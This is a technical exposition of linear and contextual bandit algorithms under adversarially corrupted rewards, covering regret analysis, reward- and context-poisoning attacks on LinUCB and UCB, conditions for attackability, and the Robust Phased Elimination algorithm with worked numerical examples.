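# Linear and contextual bandits robust to adversarially corrupted rewards

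## The linear bandit problem and what it means to corrupt rewards

In each round of a *bandit problem*, a learner picks one action and sees a noisy reward for that action only. It therefore has to divide its rounds between actions that have given high rewards so far and actions it knows too little about. In a *linear* bandit, each action is a vector, and its expected reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector θ. Under *adversarial corruption*, an attacker falsifies some of the rewards the learner sees, by a total of at most C. Researchers try to determine how much reward any learner must lose to such an attacker, and to design algorithms that lose little more than that.

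Choosing news articles for a web page is a standard example. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models the Yahoo front page as a contextual bandit problem. When a user arrives, the algorithm picks one article from a pool that editors keep changing. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so the expected reward of an article is its click-through rate. A feature vector describes the user and the article together, so the algorithm can use what it learns from one user or article when choosing for another. On a log of over 33 million events, the paper's algorithm, LinUCB, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that didn't use the features.

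Adverts work in the same way, but someone may have a reason to interfere with them. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, describe a form of click fraud in which a bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a certain advert but never clicks on it. The advert then seems to have a very low click-through rate, so a competitor gets its place. Fake reviews can harm restaurants in the same way. Corruption can also occur without malice. Building work next door can make a restaurant less attractive for a while, and ratings from that period mislead a recommendation system just as fake reviews would. In all these cases, most of the data still follow a stable pattern that a good algorithm should be able to exploit.

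### The linear model and regret

In round t of T, the learner receives a set Dₜ of available actions, each a vector with d coordinates. It plays one of them, aₜ, and without an attacker it observes

yₜ = ⟨θ, aₜ⟩ + εₜ,

where εₜ is noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The usual convention caps the length of θ and of every action at 1, so that expected rewards lie between −1 and 1. If Dₜ changes from round to round, the bandit is *contextual*, since the vectors then usually encode a context such as the user who has just arrived. The older problem with k unrelated actions, or *arms*, is a special case: let the actions be the k coordinate vectors, and θ becomes the list of their mean rewards, with d = k.

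The measure of failure is *regret*, the total expected reward lost by not playing the best available action in every round:

R = Σₜ ( max over a in Dₜ of ⟨θ, a⟩ − ⟨θ, aₜ⟩ ).

Regret excludes noise, which no learner can control, so some authors call it pseudo-regret. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never stops making serious mistakes, but if it grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

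### How LinUCB and OFUL choose an action

LinUCB and OFUL (short for "optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear") are close variants of one method. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) gives its standard analysis. Almost every robust algorithm for contextual linear bandits modifies some part of the method.

At the start of round t the algorithm estimates θ by *ridge regression*: it takes the vector that minimises the squared errors on past rewards plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², which keeps the estimate stable while data are scarce. The solution is

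θ̂ₜ = Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ aₛyₛ, with Vₜ = λI + Σₛ aₛaₛᵀ,

where both sums run over the earlier rounds s < t. The *data matrix* Vₜ records how much the learner has explored in each direction. From it comes the *uncertainty* of an action, uₜ(a) = √(aᵀVₜ⁻¹a). Take λ = 1 and coordinate vectors as actions: an action that the learner has played n times has uncertainty 1/√(n + 1), which is 1 before the first play and 0.1 after 99 plays. In general an action also becomes less uncertain when the learner plays others that point in a similar direction.

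The next ingredient is a *confidence ellipsoid*, a region around the estimate that contains the true θ with high probability. It consists of all vectors whose distance from θ̂ₜ, measured in the norm ‖x‖ = √(xᵀVₜx), is at most a radius β. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proved that θ lies inside in every round at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = R₀ √( d log((1 + t/λ)/δ) ) + √λ · S,

where R₀ is the scale of the noise and S a bound on the length of θ. Up to logarithms the radius is of order √d. The ellipsoid is thin in directions the learner has played often and long in the others.

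Li, Chu and colleagues had used a smaller factor in this radius, with no dependence on d. Its derivation requires past rewards to be independent of one another given the actions, but the algorithm's actions depend on earlier noise, which breaks the independence. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name the LinUCB paper among several that overlooked this. Their own proof holds for any rule for picking actions because it uses a concentration inequality for martingales, which are sums in which each new term has mean zero given everything that came before.

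Finally comes the choice itself. For each available action the algorithm asks for the highest expected reward that any vector in the ellipsoid would allow, and it plays the action for which this figure is largest. The maximum has a closed form, so the rule is simply

aₜ = the action in Dₜ with the largest ⟨θ̂ₜ, a⟩ + β uₜ(a).

The second term is the *exploration bonus*. The learner chooses an article with an estimated click rate of 0.04 and a bonus of 0.03 over one with an estimate of 0.06 and a bonus of 0.005. It earns a good reward if the optimism was justified, and otherwise at least reduces the uncertainty that misled it.

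This trade can be made exact. Let a* be the best action in round t and suppose that θ lies in the ellipsoid. Then

⟨θ, a*⟩ ≤ ⟨θ̂ₜ, a*⟩ + β uₜ(a*) ≤ ⟨θ̂ₜ, aₜ⟩ + β uₜ(aₜ) ≤ ⟨θ, aₜ⟩ + 2β uₜ(aₜ).

The outer two inequalities hold because θ is in the ellipsoid, and the middle one holds because of the choice rule. So the regret of a single round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the action the learner played.

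### The elliptical potential lemma

It remains to add up the uncertainties. The *elliptical potential lemma* bounds their squares. With λ ≥ 1 and actions of length at most 1,

Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)² ≤ 2 log( det V / det λI ) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/(dλ)),

where V is the data matrix after the last round. The proof is short. Playing aₜ multiplies the determinant of the data matrix by exactly 1 + uₜ(aₜ)², so the logarithm of the total growth is the sum of the terms log(1 + uₜ(aₜ)²). Each squared uncertainty lies between 0 and 1, and in that range x ≤ 2 log(1 + x), which gives the first inequality. For the second, the determinant is the product of d eigenvalues whose sum is at most dλ + T, and such a product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

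For example, with T = 1,000,000 rounds, d = 10 and λ = 1, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about 230, whichever actions the learner chooses. So at most 921 rounds can have an uncertainty of one half or more.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the bound on squares into one on the uncertainties themselves, Σₜ uₜ(aₜ) ≤ √(2dT log(1 + T/(dλ))). Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, derive this form by a different route, through the growth of the individual eigenvalues, and point to an earlier lower bound which shows that its growth in T is the best possible. Multiplying by 2β gives

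R ≤ 2β √(2dT log(1 + T/(dλ))),

and since β is of order √d, regret is of order d√T.

In the setting above, the bound without constants and logarithms is d√T = 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The full bound is much larger. With unit noise and a failure probability of 1%, β is about 14.6, the uncertainties can sum to about 15,200, and the full bound is roughly 440,000. Such bounds are therefore useful for comparing how the loss grows with T, d and C, but they are poor forecasts of the loss itself.

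The lemma is still widely used, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends it to data matrices that start out close to zero. For studying corruption, the lemma's most useful feature is that its data matrix depends only on the actions, so it holds whatever an attacker does to the rewards. An attack can break the argument only at the step that assumes θ lies in the ellipsoid.

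### Adding an attacker

With corruption, the learner observes

yₜ = ⟨θ, aₜ⟩ + εₜ + cₜ(aₜ),

where cₜ(a) is the change that the attacker makes to the reward if the learner plays a. The regression takes these changes in along with everything else, and they shift the estimate by Vₜ⁻¹ Σₛ aₛcₛ(aₛ). He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, note that the standard way of bounding this shift, in the norm that defines the ellipsoid, gives something of order C. The radius, meanwhile, is of order √d. At d = 10 and C = 100 that is about 3 against 100, so θ may lie far outside the ellipsoid, and the guarantee lapses.

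How much harm a given budget can do depends on what the attacker knows when it acts. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, assume a *strong adversary*, who knows θ, sees both the action and the noise, and only then decides on the change. The budget limits the changes that the attacker actually makes:

C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|.

The *weak adversary* of Lykouris and colleagues knows the whole history and the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose, but has to fix a change for every action before the learner draws one. The measure that goes with it counts the largest planned change in each round, whether or not it takes effect:

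C∞ = Σₜ max over a of |cₜ(a)|.

Since the maximum covers the action that the learner played, C is never larger than C∞.

Strong and weak adversaries can be distinguished by when they act or by how their corruption is counted, and *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two descriptions are equivalent. A strong adversary could plan a corruption for each possible action in advance and then apply only the one for the action the learner takes, so its total corruption is C. A weak adversary must commit to an amount that covers every action the learner might draw, and these amounts add up to C∞.

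A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Let there be two actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let θ = (0.7, 0.4), so the first is better by 0.3. For 10,000 rounds the attacker plans to take 0.5 off the reward of the first action and to leave the second alone. The first action now seems to pay 0.2. Suppose the learner tries it 200 times in this period and otherwise plays the second. Then

- C = 200 × 0.5 = 100,
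- C∞ = 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000,
- regret = 9,800 × 0.3 = 2,940.

The attack is the same in both lines; only the bookkeeping differs. Constants aside, an algorithm whose guarantee allows extra regret of order C∞ may behave like this learner, whereas a guarantee of order C rules such behaviour out. Bounds in terms of C are therefore the stronger kind. (The gap depends on the learner's randomness: an attacker who can predict the next action need plan a change for that action alone, and the two measures coincide.)

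### Why regret counts clean rewards

Regret is still defined with ⟨θ, a⟩ as the value of an action, so the falsified part of a reward counts neither for nor against the learner. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, defend this choice by arguing that a platform that suffers from click fraud or fake reviews wants to do well with its genuine users and doesn't care what the bots appear to like. The alternative is to include the corruption when calculating the learner's reward. Bogunovic and colleagues regard both definitions as legitimate, depending on whether the platform benefits from a fake click.

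The two versions of regret differ by at most order C, so a bound that already contains a term of order C absorbs the difference. The learner's total reward changes by at most C. If the best action's total also includes the changes that the attacker had planned for it, the benchmark changes by at most C∞, which is the budget in the papers that define regret this way.

A construction by Gupta and colleagues shows the difference between measuring regret on clean and on corrupted rewards, and also yields a lower bound. Before corruption, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 200 rounds, the attacker flips a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, for an expected total corruption of 100. Each arm then gives 1 half of the time, so no algorithm can tell them apart during these rounds. The better arm's clean rewards total 200, while a learner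 that can only guess gets about 100, so regret on clean rewards is about 100. Each arm's corrupted rewards total about 100, so regret on corrupted rewards is close to zero.

This explains how EXP3, an algorithm for fully adversarial rewards, can guarantee regret of order √T on the corrupted rewards at any level of corruption. Gains on the corrupted rounds offset its losses on the uncorrupted ones, but no such offset occurs when regret is measured on the clean rewards. Extending the construction to 2C rounds gives regret of order C for every algorithm, even one that knows C beforehand.

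### From a multiplicative to an additive corruption term

If regret of order C is unavoidable, the best we can hope for is an *additive* bound of the form √T + C, which is the regret of the uncorrupted problem plus a term of order C. In a *multiplicative* bound, of the form C√T, corruption scales up the whole regret. Suppose T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, and drop constants and logarithms. Adding C to d√T gives 10,100, while multiplying them gives 1,000,000. That is an average regret of 1 per round, and a learner that plays at random may do as well. With an additive bound, protection against an attacker also adds almost nothing to the regret when there is no attack, which is what a user of these algorithms would want.

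Lykouris and colleagues introduced the corruption model for k independent arms and proved the first regret bound for it. Their algorithm runs several elimination procedures side by side, some fast but fragile and others slow but robust. It uses a slow procedure only with some small probability p, so that procedure receives, in expectation, only a fraction p of the corruption. The slow procedures can also eliminate arms from the fast ones. The algorithm works without knowing C, and its regret is of order kC Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ up to logarithms, where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. This is kC times the usual bound.

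A year later Gupta and colleagues reduced this bound to kC + Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ with a simpler algorithm, BARBAR, which never permanently discards an arm. It works in epochs of growing length and plays each arm about 1/Δ̂ᵢ² times per epoch, where Δ̂ᵢ is the gap estimated from the previous epoch alone. An arm that the attacker has made look bad still gets a few plays in every epoch, so its estimate can recover, and the influence of an early attack fades as the epochs lengthen. For k = 10 arms with gaps of about 0.003, the hardest size for a million rounds, the uncorrupted regret is about 3,200. With a corruption budget of C = 100, the new bound adds 1,000 to this, while the older bound gives 3.2 million, which is more than the learner could lose.

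Later papers apply the model to related problems, including arms linked by a graph and pairwise comparisons. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) applies it to cascading bandits, where the learner presents a ranked list.

Li, Lou and Shan (2019), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*, took the step to linear rewards, for a fixed set of actions in the shape of a polytope. They inscribe an ellipsoid in the polytope and use its d axes as exploration actions, since every other action is a combination of these with coefficients of at most 2d. In each epoch the algorithm mixes random plays of the axes with plays of the action that looked best in the epoch before. It estimates θ one axis at a time, because ordinary least squares would tie the rounds together in a way that defeats the usual concentration inequalities. With logarithms dropped, regret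 is at most of order

d^(5/2) C/Δ + d⁶/Δ²,

where Δ is the gap between the best and the second-best corner. The corruption term is additive and the algorithm does not need to know C, but strict separation of exploration from exploitation costs an extra factor 1/Δ.

The dependence on d is a more serious weakness. At d = 10 and Δ = 0.5, the second term alone is 4,000,000, twice the maximum possible regret over a million rounds, so the bound is informative only for much longer horizons. It also converts poorly into a bound without gaps. Bogunovic and colleagues calculate that the conversion would give T^(2/3) + √(CT) at best. Leaving out d, this is 20,000 in the running example, compared with 1,100 for √T + C. All three of these early works also assume the weak adversary, so the C in their bounds is C∞. No one had yet proved an additive bound for linear rewards that needed no gap and held against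 an attacker who sees the action first.

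## How a small budget defeats standard algorithms

An attacker who sees each action before deciding whether to change the reward can defeat a standard algorithm by falsifying very few rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who sits between a website and its users, such as a seller who wants the site to recommend one product to everybody. The attacker sees the context and the arm that the learner plays, and may then replace the reward. The attack succeeds if the learner plays the attacker's *target* arm in all but a vanishing fraction of the T rounds, while the total change to the rewards also becomes negligible compared with T.

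Their model differs slightly from the one with a single θ. All arms share one context vector xₜ, and each arm has its own unknown vector θₐ, so the learner runs a separate regression for every arm. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The attacker leaves the reward unchanged when the learner plays the target arm and replaces it with mean-zero random noise when the learner plays any other arm. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm in every context, so any algorithm with sublinear regret will learn to play it.

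The learner's regret guarantee then limits the total corruption the attacker needs. Let Δ be the smallest expected reward of the target arm over all contexts. In the falsified problem, each play of a non-target arm adds at least Δ to the regret, so an algorithm with regret R(T) makes at most R(T)/Δ such plays. The attacker alters rewards only in those rounds, by at most 1 each time apart from noise. For LinUCB, Garcelon and colleagues show that the number of non-target plays is at most of order k d²(log T)²/Δ². For a variant of the attack that lowers rewards only as far as confidence bounds require, they give total corruption of order log T. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker who instead raised the target's rewards would have to alter them in almost every round to succeed.

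In simulations with ten arms, 30 dimensions and a million rounds, LinUCB played the target an average of 86,732 times without an attack and 995,579 times with one. The attacker therefore had to falsify only about 4,400 rewards. LinUCB's true regret grew linearly because the target was not the best arm in every context. The target received 86% of plays on real joke ratings and 93% on real film ratings. Exp4, a contextual relative of EXP3, was also vulnerable and played the target 993,673 times in the simulations, because its guarantee too covers only the corrupted rewards.

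The falsified rewards are also hard to detect without prior knowledge of the arms, because they come from a fixed distribution that fits the learner's assumptions.

### Why the learner does not find out

Two actions are enough to show the mechanism. The actions are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), with θ = (0.7, 0.4), unit noise, a failure probability of 1% and T = 1,000,000. The attacker wants the learner to play the second action, so it lowers the first action's mean reward from 0.7 to 0 each time the learner plays it.

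By the end of the run LinUCB's radius β is about 7.1. After n plays the first action has an estimate near 0 and a bonus of 7.1/√(n + 1), while the second has an estimate near 0.4 and hardly any bonus left. LinUCB returns to the first action only while its bonus exceeds about 0.41, which gives roughly 300 plays. So

- the attacker pays 300 × 0.7 = 210,
- the learner loses 999,700 × 0.3, or about 300,000.

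Over ten million rounds, the regret would rise to three million, but the attacker's total corruption would rise only to about 240 because β² grows like log T. LinUCB would try the first action just 40 more times in the additional nine million rounds.

Optimism normally corrects an underestimate, because an action that looks poor through bad luck keeps a large bonus, so the learner tries it again and gets new rewards. Under this attack, each new trial brings another false reward, which keeps the estimate low and shrinks the bonus, so the trials become rarer. The attacker needs a large enough budget to outlast the early testing. It would exhaust a budget of 100 after 143 false rewards, a few thousand rounds in. From then on, each honest reward would, on average, raise the estimate by more than it shrank the bonus, and LinUCB would soon return to the better action.

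The same weakness appears in the regret proof. With λ = 1, corruption of total size C shifts the estimated reward of an action a by at most C uₜ(a). The chain of inequalities that bounded the regret of a round by 2β uₜ(aₜ) now gives

(2β + C) uₜ(aₜ) + C uₜ(a*).

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the first term over rounds, since aₜ is the action the learner played. But the second term contains the uncertainty of the best action, a*, which the learner has stopped playing. That uncertainty need not shrink, so the sum of the second term can grow linearly in T.

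Jun and colleagues had found this weakness earlier in UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for unrelated arms. Their attacker doesn't need to know the mean rewards. It estimates them during play and keeps the average reward of every other arm at least a margin Δ₀ below that of the target. With high probability, UCB then plays each of those arms at most 2 + 9σ² log T/Δ₀² times in T rounds, where σ is the scale of the noise. For ten arms and Δ₀ = σ, this bound limits the nine other arms to a total of 1,137 plays in a million rounds.

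A wider margin requires a larger corruption each time but reduces the number of trials in proportion to the square of the margin. An attacker who knows T can therefore choose a margin of order √(log T) and bring the total corruption down to the same order. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved the first lower bound on the total corruption such attacks need and gave an attack on UCB that nearly matches it, also of order √(log T).

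A more cautious algorithm can increase the corruption needed for an attack by retrying poor-looking actions more often. The attack still succeeds if the attacker's budget is large enough to corrupt every one of those trials. A general lower bound for learners that do not know C is based on this idea.

### Four attacks used as tests

To test their algorithms, Bogunovic and colleagues adapted two of these attacks to a single shared θ and added others. Each attack runs until the budget is gone.

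- The Garcelon attack leaves the target action alone and pushes the reward of every other action down to −1, the lowest possible value.
- The Oracle attack, from Jun and colleagues, uses knowledge of θ to push other rewards to just below the target's (by 0.01 in the experiments), and leaves alone any that are already lower.
- Flip-θ has no target and reverses the sign of every expected reward, which uses up the budget quickly.
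- Top-N is meant for algorithms that discard actions for good, and pushes the reward to −1 whenever the learner plays one of the N best actions still in use.

In one experiment, LinUCB ran for 40,000 rounds with 50 actions in five dimensions and a corruption budget of C = 150. Its average regret over ten runs was close to that of an algorithm built for robustness, but in the two worst runs regret was still growing linearly at the end. With a budget of this size, luck partly determines whether the attacker's budget outlasts the algorithm's exploration, so average regret is a poor measure of the risk.

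### When the actions themselves block an attack

In the model of Garcelon and colleagues, a lie about one arm has no effect on the estimates for the others. With a shared θ it does, and this can work against the attacker. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, give an example with θ = (1, 1) and three actions (longer than 1, to keep the arithmetic simple):

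| Action | True reward | Estimated reward if the learner's estimate is (α, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the target | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2 + α |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 − α |

In this example, an attacker can't make LinUCB play the target nearly always if the total corruption is sublinear in T. If it could, almost all of the target's rewards would be uncorrupted, so LinUCB would correctly estimate the second coordinate of θ as 1. Whatever its estimate α of the first coordinate, the estimated rewards of the other two actions would add up to 4, so at least one of them would be 2 or more, which is higher than the target's 1. The attack works if the third action is removed. The attacker can then generate rewards from the false vector (−2, 1), which leaves the target's expected reward at 1 and lowers that of (1, 2) to 0.

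The general condition has the same form. Let ã be the target. The attacker looks for a false vector θ′, of length at most 1, such that

⟨θ′, ã⟩ = ⟨θ, ã⟩ and ⟨θ′, ã⟩ ≥ ⟨θ′, a⟩ + ε for every other action a,

with ε as large as possible. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves. Wang and colleagues proved that an attack of sublinear cost can succeed against every algorithm with sublinear regret if the largest ε is positive, and that otherwise at least one such algorithm resists all of them.

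One half of the proof constructs an attack. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone and draws all others from θ′, so the learner sees a consistent linear bandit whose best action is ã. The other half shows that LinUCB, with a suitable λ, resists attack. If an attack did succeed, LinUCB's estimate along ã would converge to the truth, and the bonus of ã would fall below the bonuses of the rarely played actions. For ã to still win, the rest of the estimate would have to make it look strictly best, and the estimate would then itself be a θ′ with positive ε.

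The condition is easy to meet when the arms are unrelated. If the target arm's expected reward is positive, the attacker can keep that arm's coordinate of θ and set all the others to zero. Garcelon and colleagues use this attack.

This protection applies only to a particular target, though. In the three-action example, suppose the attacker promotes (−1, 2) instead. The false vector (−1, 0) keeps that action's reward at 1 and gives the other two 0 and −1, so the condition holds. The learner then loses 2 per round, the same as it would have lost on the first target. An attacker who needs to promote one particular product may fail here, but one who only wants to do damage will succeed.

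An attacker who does not know θ has to learn the target's true reward before testing the condition. In the two-stage attack by Wang and colleagues, the attacker first falsifies all rewards so that the target looks best, while recording the target's true rewards. It then computes θ′ and uses it for the rest of the attack. Their bound on the total corruption is of order T^(3/4) against LinUCB and T^(4/5) against Robust Phased Elimination, which Bogunovic and colleagues designed to withstand corruption. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 32,000 and 63,000. The second figure is consistent with the algorithm's robustness guarantee, which for an unknown budget covers only corruption of smaller order than √T, which is 1,000 here.

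They also remark that LinUCB keeps sublinear regret under any corruption of smaller order than √T, but their derivation uses an exploration bonus that already allows for the corruption. The claim does not hold for the ordinary bonus, since the two-action attack above causes linear regret and needs a corruption budget of only about log T.

In experiments with 30 random actions in ten dimensions and 10,000 rounds, both algorithms ended up playing the target most of the time. Attacks on Robust Phased Elimination needed more total corruption and got the target played less often, and the two-stage attack needed more corruption than an attack given θ from the start. Wang and colleagues redrew every random environment until it met the condition, so these runs confirm that the attack works when the condition holds, but they don't measure how often a real problem would be vulnerable.

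*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to *linear Markov decision processes*, where an action also affects which state comes next, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector. The attacker now has a target policy, which prescribes an action for every state. It looks for false reward vectors, one for each step of an episode, that make the prescribed action's long-run value at least ε higher than any other action's in every state the policy visits. These vectors must leave the rewards of the prescribed actions unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy.

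Again, an attack of sublinear cost exists exactly when the largest ε is positive. For single-step episodes, the result reduces to that of Wang and colleagues. If ε is not positive, even LSVI-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm with no special defences, resists such attacks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also learned linear approximations of several deep reinforcement learning environments and solved the program for those. The environments classed as vulnerable were markedly easier to attack than those classed as robust, but the theorem's guarantee covers only the linear approximations, not the original environments.

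### Learned attacks on the context

An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and falsify the context before the learner chooses. In a linear model, this also acts as a reward attack, because if the learner sees a + δ in place of a, the reward it receives differs by ⟨θ, δ⟩ from the linear model's value for a + δ. The false context also misleads the learner's choice in the same round.

Garcelon and colleagues showed in simulations that an attacker can raise the share of target-arm plays from 29% to 99% by stretching the context whenever LinUCB is about to play a non-target arm. Three of the ten arms were targets. But the attacker has to predict LinUCB's choice exactly. The same attack only raised the share from 27% to 31% against linear Thompson sampling, which chooses partly at random.

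Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, present AdvBandit, an attacker that needs no inside knowledge. It observes only the contexts and the learner's choices, never the rewards or the learner's parameters. From recent choices it fits a model of the learner's current estimates and uncertainty, and it refits this model regularly because the learner keeps changing. It saves its budget for rounds in which an attack seems likely to succeed, do damage and escape notice. It then uses its own bandit algorithm to set the weights on effectiveness, avoiding statistical detection and smoothness over time, and takes gradient steps on the fitted model to find a small change to the context.

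The tests used the Yelp, MovieLens and Disin datasets. They ran for 5,000 rounds, of which the attacker could falsify 200 in the standard setting. Against R-NeuralUCB, a robust algorithm based on neural networks, AdvBandit caused 2.8 times as much regret as earlier attacks. The learner played the attacker's target in 47% to 55% of cases across a range of budgets, compared with 21% to 33% under the best earlier attack.

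On the Yelp data, 78.8% of attacks succeeded against NeuralUCB, which has no defences against corruption. The success rate was lower for two algorithms that do, at 58.2% for RobustBandit, which is linear, and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB.

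## Robust Phased Elimination: a fixed set of actions

LinUCB fails under attack because it stops playing the best action, and its uncertainty about that action then stops shrinking. Robust Phased Elimination works in epochs and sets the schedule of actions before each epoch starts, so rewards observed during an epoch don't affect which actions it plays in that epoch. The schedule reduces the uncertainty about every action that might still be the best. At the end of the epoch, the algorithm discards actions whose estimated rewards are too far below the highest estimate, after allowing for corruption.

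Bogunovic and colleagues proved an additive regret bound for this algorithm against a strong adversary, with no assumption about gaps. Three of these four researchers had earlier proved only a multiplicative bound, for a wider class of reward functions, and had left the additive one as an open problem. Unlike LinUCB, this algorithm requires the same k actions to be available in every round.

The algorithm modifies Phased Elimination, which Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) applied to *misspecified* linear bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. In that setting, each action's expected reward differs from a linear function by a fixed amount of at most ε. There is no adversary, but the misspecification causes similar errors in the estimate of θ, and Bogunovic and colleagues reuse part of the argument.

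### The steps of an epoch

Each epoch has a length parameter m, which starts at m₀ = 4d(log log d + 18) and doubles with each new epoch.

The learner first computes a *design* ζ, which gives the actions still in use weights that add up to 1. If it divided m plays in proportion to these weights, the data matrix would be mΓ, with Γ = Σₐ ζ(a) aaᵀ, and the squared uncertainty of an action b would be bᵀΓ⁻¹b/m. An *optimal design* minimizes the largest of these uncertainties.

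The maximum of aᵀΓ⁻¹a over the actions can't be below d, because its weighted average over the design is the trace of Γ⁻¹Γ, which is d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that for any set of actions, some design attains exactly d using at most d(d + 1)/2 of them. Geometrically, these actions lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid centered at the origin that contains the whole set. Robust Phased Elimination only requires a maximum of 2d, which a standard algorithm can reach in polynomial time with at most m₀ actions.

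Next come the plays. An action with positive weight gets

u(a) = ⌈m · max{ζ(a), ν}⌉

plays, and the others get none. The parameter ν sets a minimum, so that the learner plays even an action of tiny weight at least νm times. The theorems use ν = 1/m₀, which keeps the epoch to at most 4m rounds.

The learner then estimates θ from the rewards of this epoch alone. Whatever the attacker did in earlier epochs has no influence on the new estimate, although an action discarded earlier does not come back. Finally, the learner keeps an action a if its estimated reward is within a threshold of the highest:

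max over a′ of ⟨θ̂, a′ − a⟩ ≤ 2√( (4d/m) log(1/δ) ) + (2C/(νm)) √( 4d(1 + νm₀) ).

The first term accounts for noise and also appears in the non-robust version. The second, proportional to C, accounts for corruption. Then m doubles and the learner computes a new design for the surviving actions.

### A small example

Let θ = (0.7, 0.4) again, and let the actions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), with expected rewards of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.55. The attacker has a budget of C = 100, and the current epoch has m = 200.

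Putting half the weight on each of the first two actions gives Γ = I/2, so bᵀΓ⁻¹b is 2 for those two and 1 for the third. The maximum equals d, so this design is optimal. The learner plays the first two actions 100 times each and the third not at all, because it can work out the third action's reward from the other two. With ν = 0.05 the minimum would be 10 plays, which has no effect here because the first two actions already get 100 each.

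The attacker uses its whole budget at once and subtracts 1 from every reward of the first action. Ignoring noise, the estimate is θ̂ = (−0.3, 0.4), and the three estimated rewards are −0.3, 0.4 and 0.05. The first action is actually the best, but its estimated reward is now 0.7 below the second's. At δ = 0.1 the noise term of the threshold is 0.61, so the non-robust version would permanently discard the best action. Its best remaining choice would be the third action, which loses 0.15 per round, or about 150,000 over a million rounds.

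For the corruption term, the example uses a simpler margin of 2dC/m, from a related algorithm by Liu and colleagues. It is 2 here, which raises the threshold to 2.61, and all three actions survive. The budget is now gone, and later epochs yield honest estimates:

| m | Noise term | Corruption term | Threshold | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 2.61 | none |
| 400 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.43 | none |
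| 800 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | none |
| 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.46 | none |
| 3,200 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.28 | (0, 1), which trails by 0.3 |
| 6,400 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 | none |
| 12,800 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 | (0.5, 0.5), which trails by 0.15 |

Once (0, 1) is eliminated, the new design divides the plays between the two remaining actions, and the learner plays (0.5, 0.5) for the first time. After about 25,000 rounds, only the best action is left, and the total regret is about 2,400. Without an attack, the non-robust version would have reached the same point with a regret of about 1,200. The margin therefore roughly doubles the regret, whether or not anyone attacks.

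### The estimator is ordinary least squares

Bogunovic and colleagues list a "different and more robust estimator" among their changes to Phased Elimination. Their formula replaces each reward by the average reward of its action over the epoch:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₜ Aₜ · (1/u(Aₜ)) · Σ_{s: Aₛ = Aₜ} Yₛ, with V = Σₐ u(a) aaᵀ,

where Aₜ and Yₜ are the action and the reward in round t of the epoch. They explain that the averaging reduces the effect of an attack.

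But the formula gives the same vector as ordinary least squares. Collect the terms of the outer sum that belong to one action a. There are u(a) of them, all equal to a/u(a) times the sum of that action's rewards. Together they make a times the sum of its rewards, because u(a) cancels. Adding up over the actions gives

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σₛ AₛYₛ,

which is the least-squares estimate, and also the formula that Lattimore and colleagues use in the non-robust algorithm. Least squares already averages repeated plays of an action, so doing it explicitly changes nothing. In the example, a single lie of size 1 about the first action moves its estimate by 1/100 under either formula.

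The proof by Bogunovic and colleagues makes this simplification for the noise, where the averages disappear from one line to the next, but keeps the averages in the corruption term. The algorithm's protection must therefore come from the way it spreads its plays (including the minimum), the fresh data in each epoch and the wider threshold, rather than from the averages.

### The regret bound for a known budget

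Theorem 1 of Bogunovic and colleagues states that, if the learner knows C, then with probability at least 1 − δ regret is at most of order

√( dT log(k/δ) ) + d^(3/2) C log T,

apart from factors of log log(dT). In the running setting of T = 1,000,000, d = 10 and C = 100, with constants and logarithms dropped, both terms happen to be about 3,160. If there are very many actions, the learner can work with a fine grid of them, and log k is then of order d log T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses Robust Phased Elimination as a component, states the bound in this form, with d√T as the first term. That raises the first term to 10,000 and leaves the second as it was.

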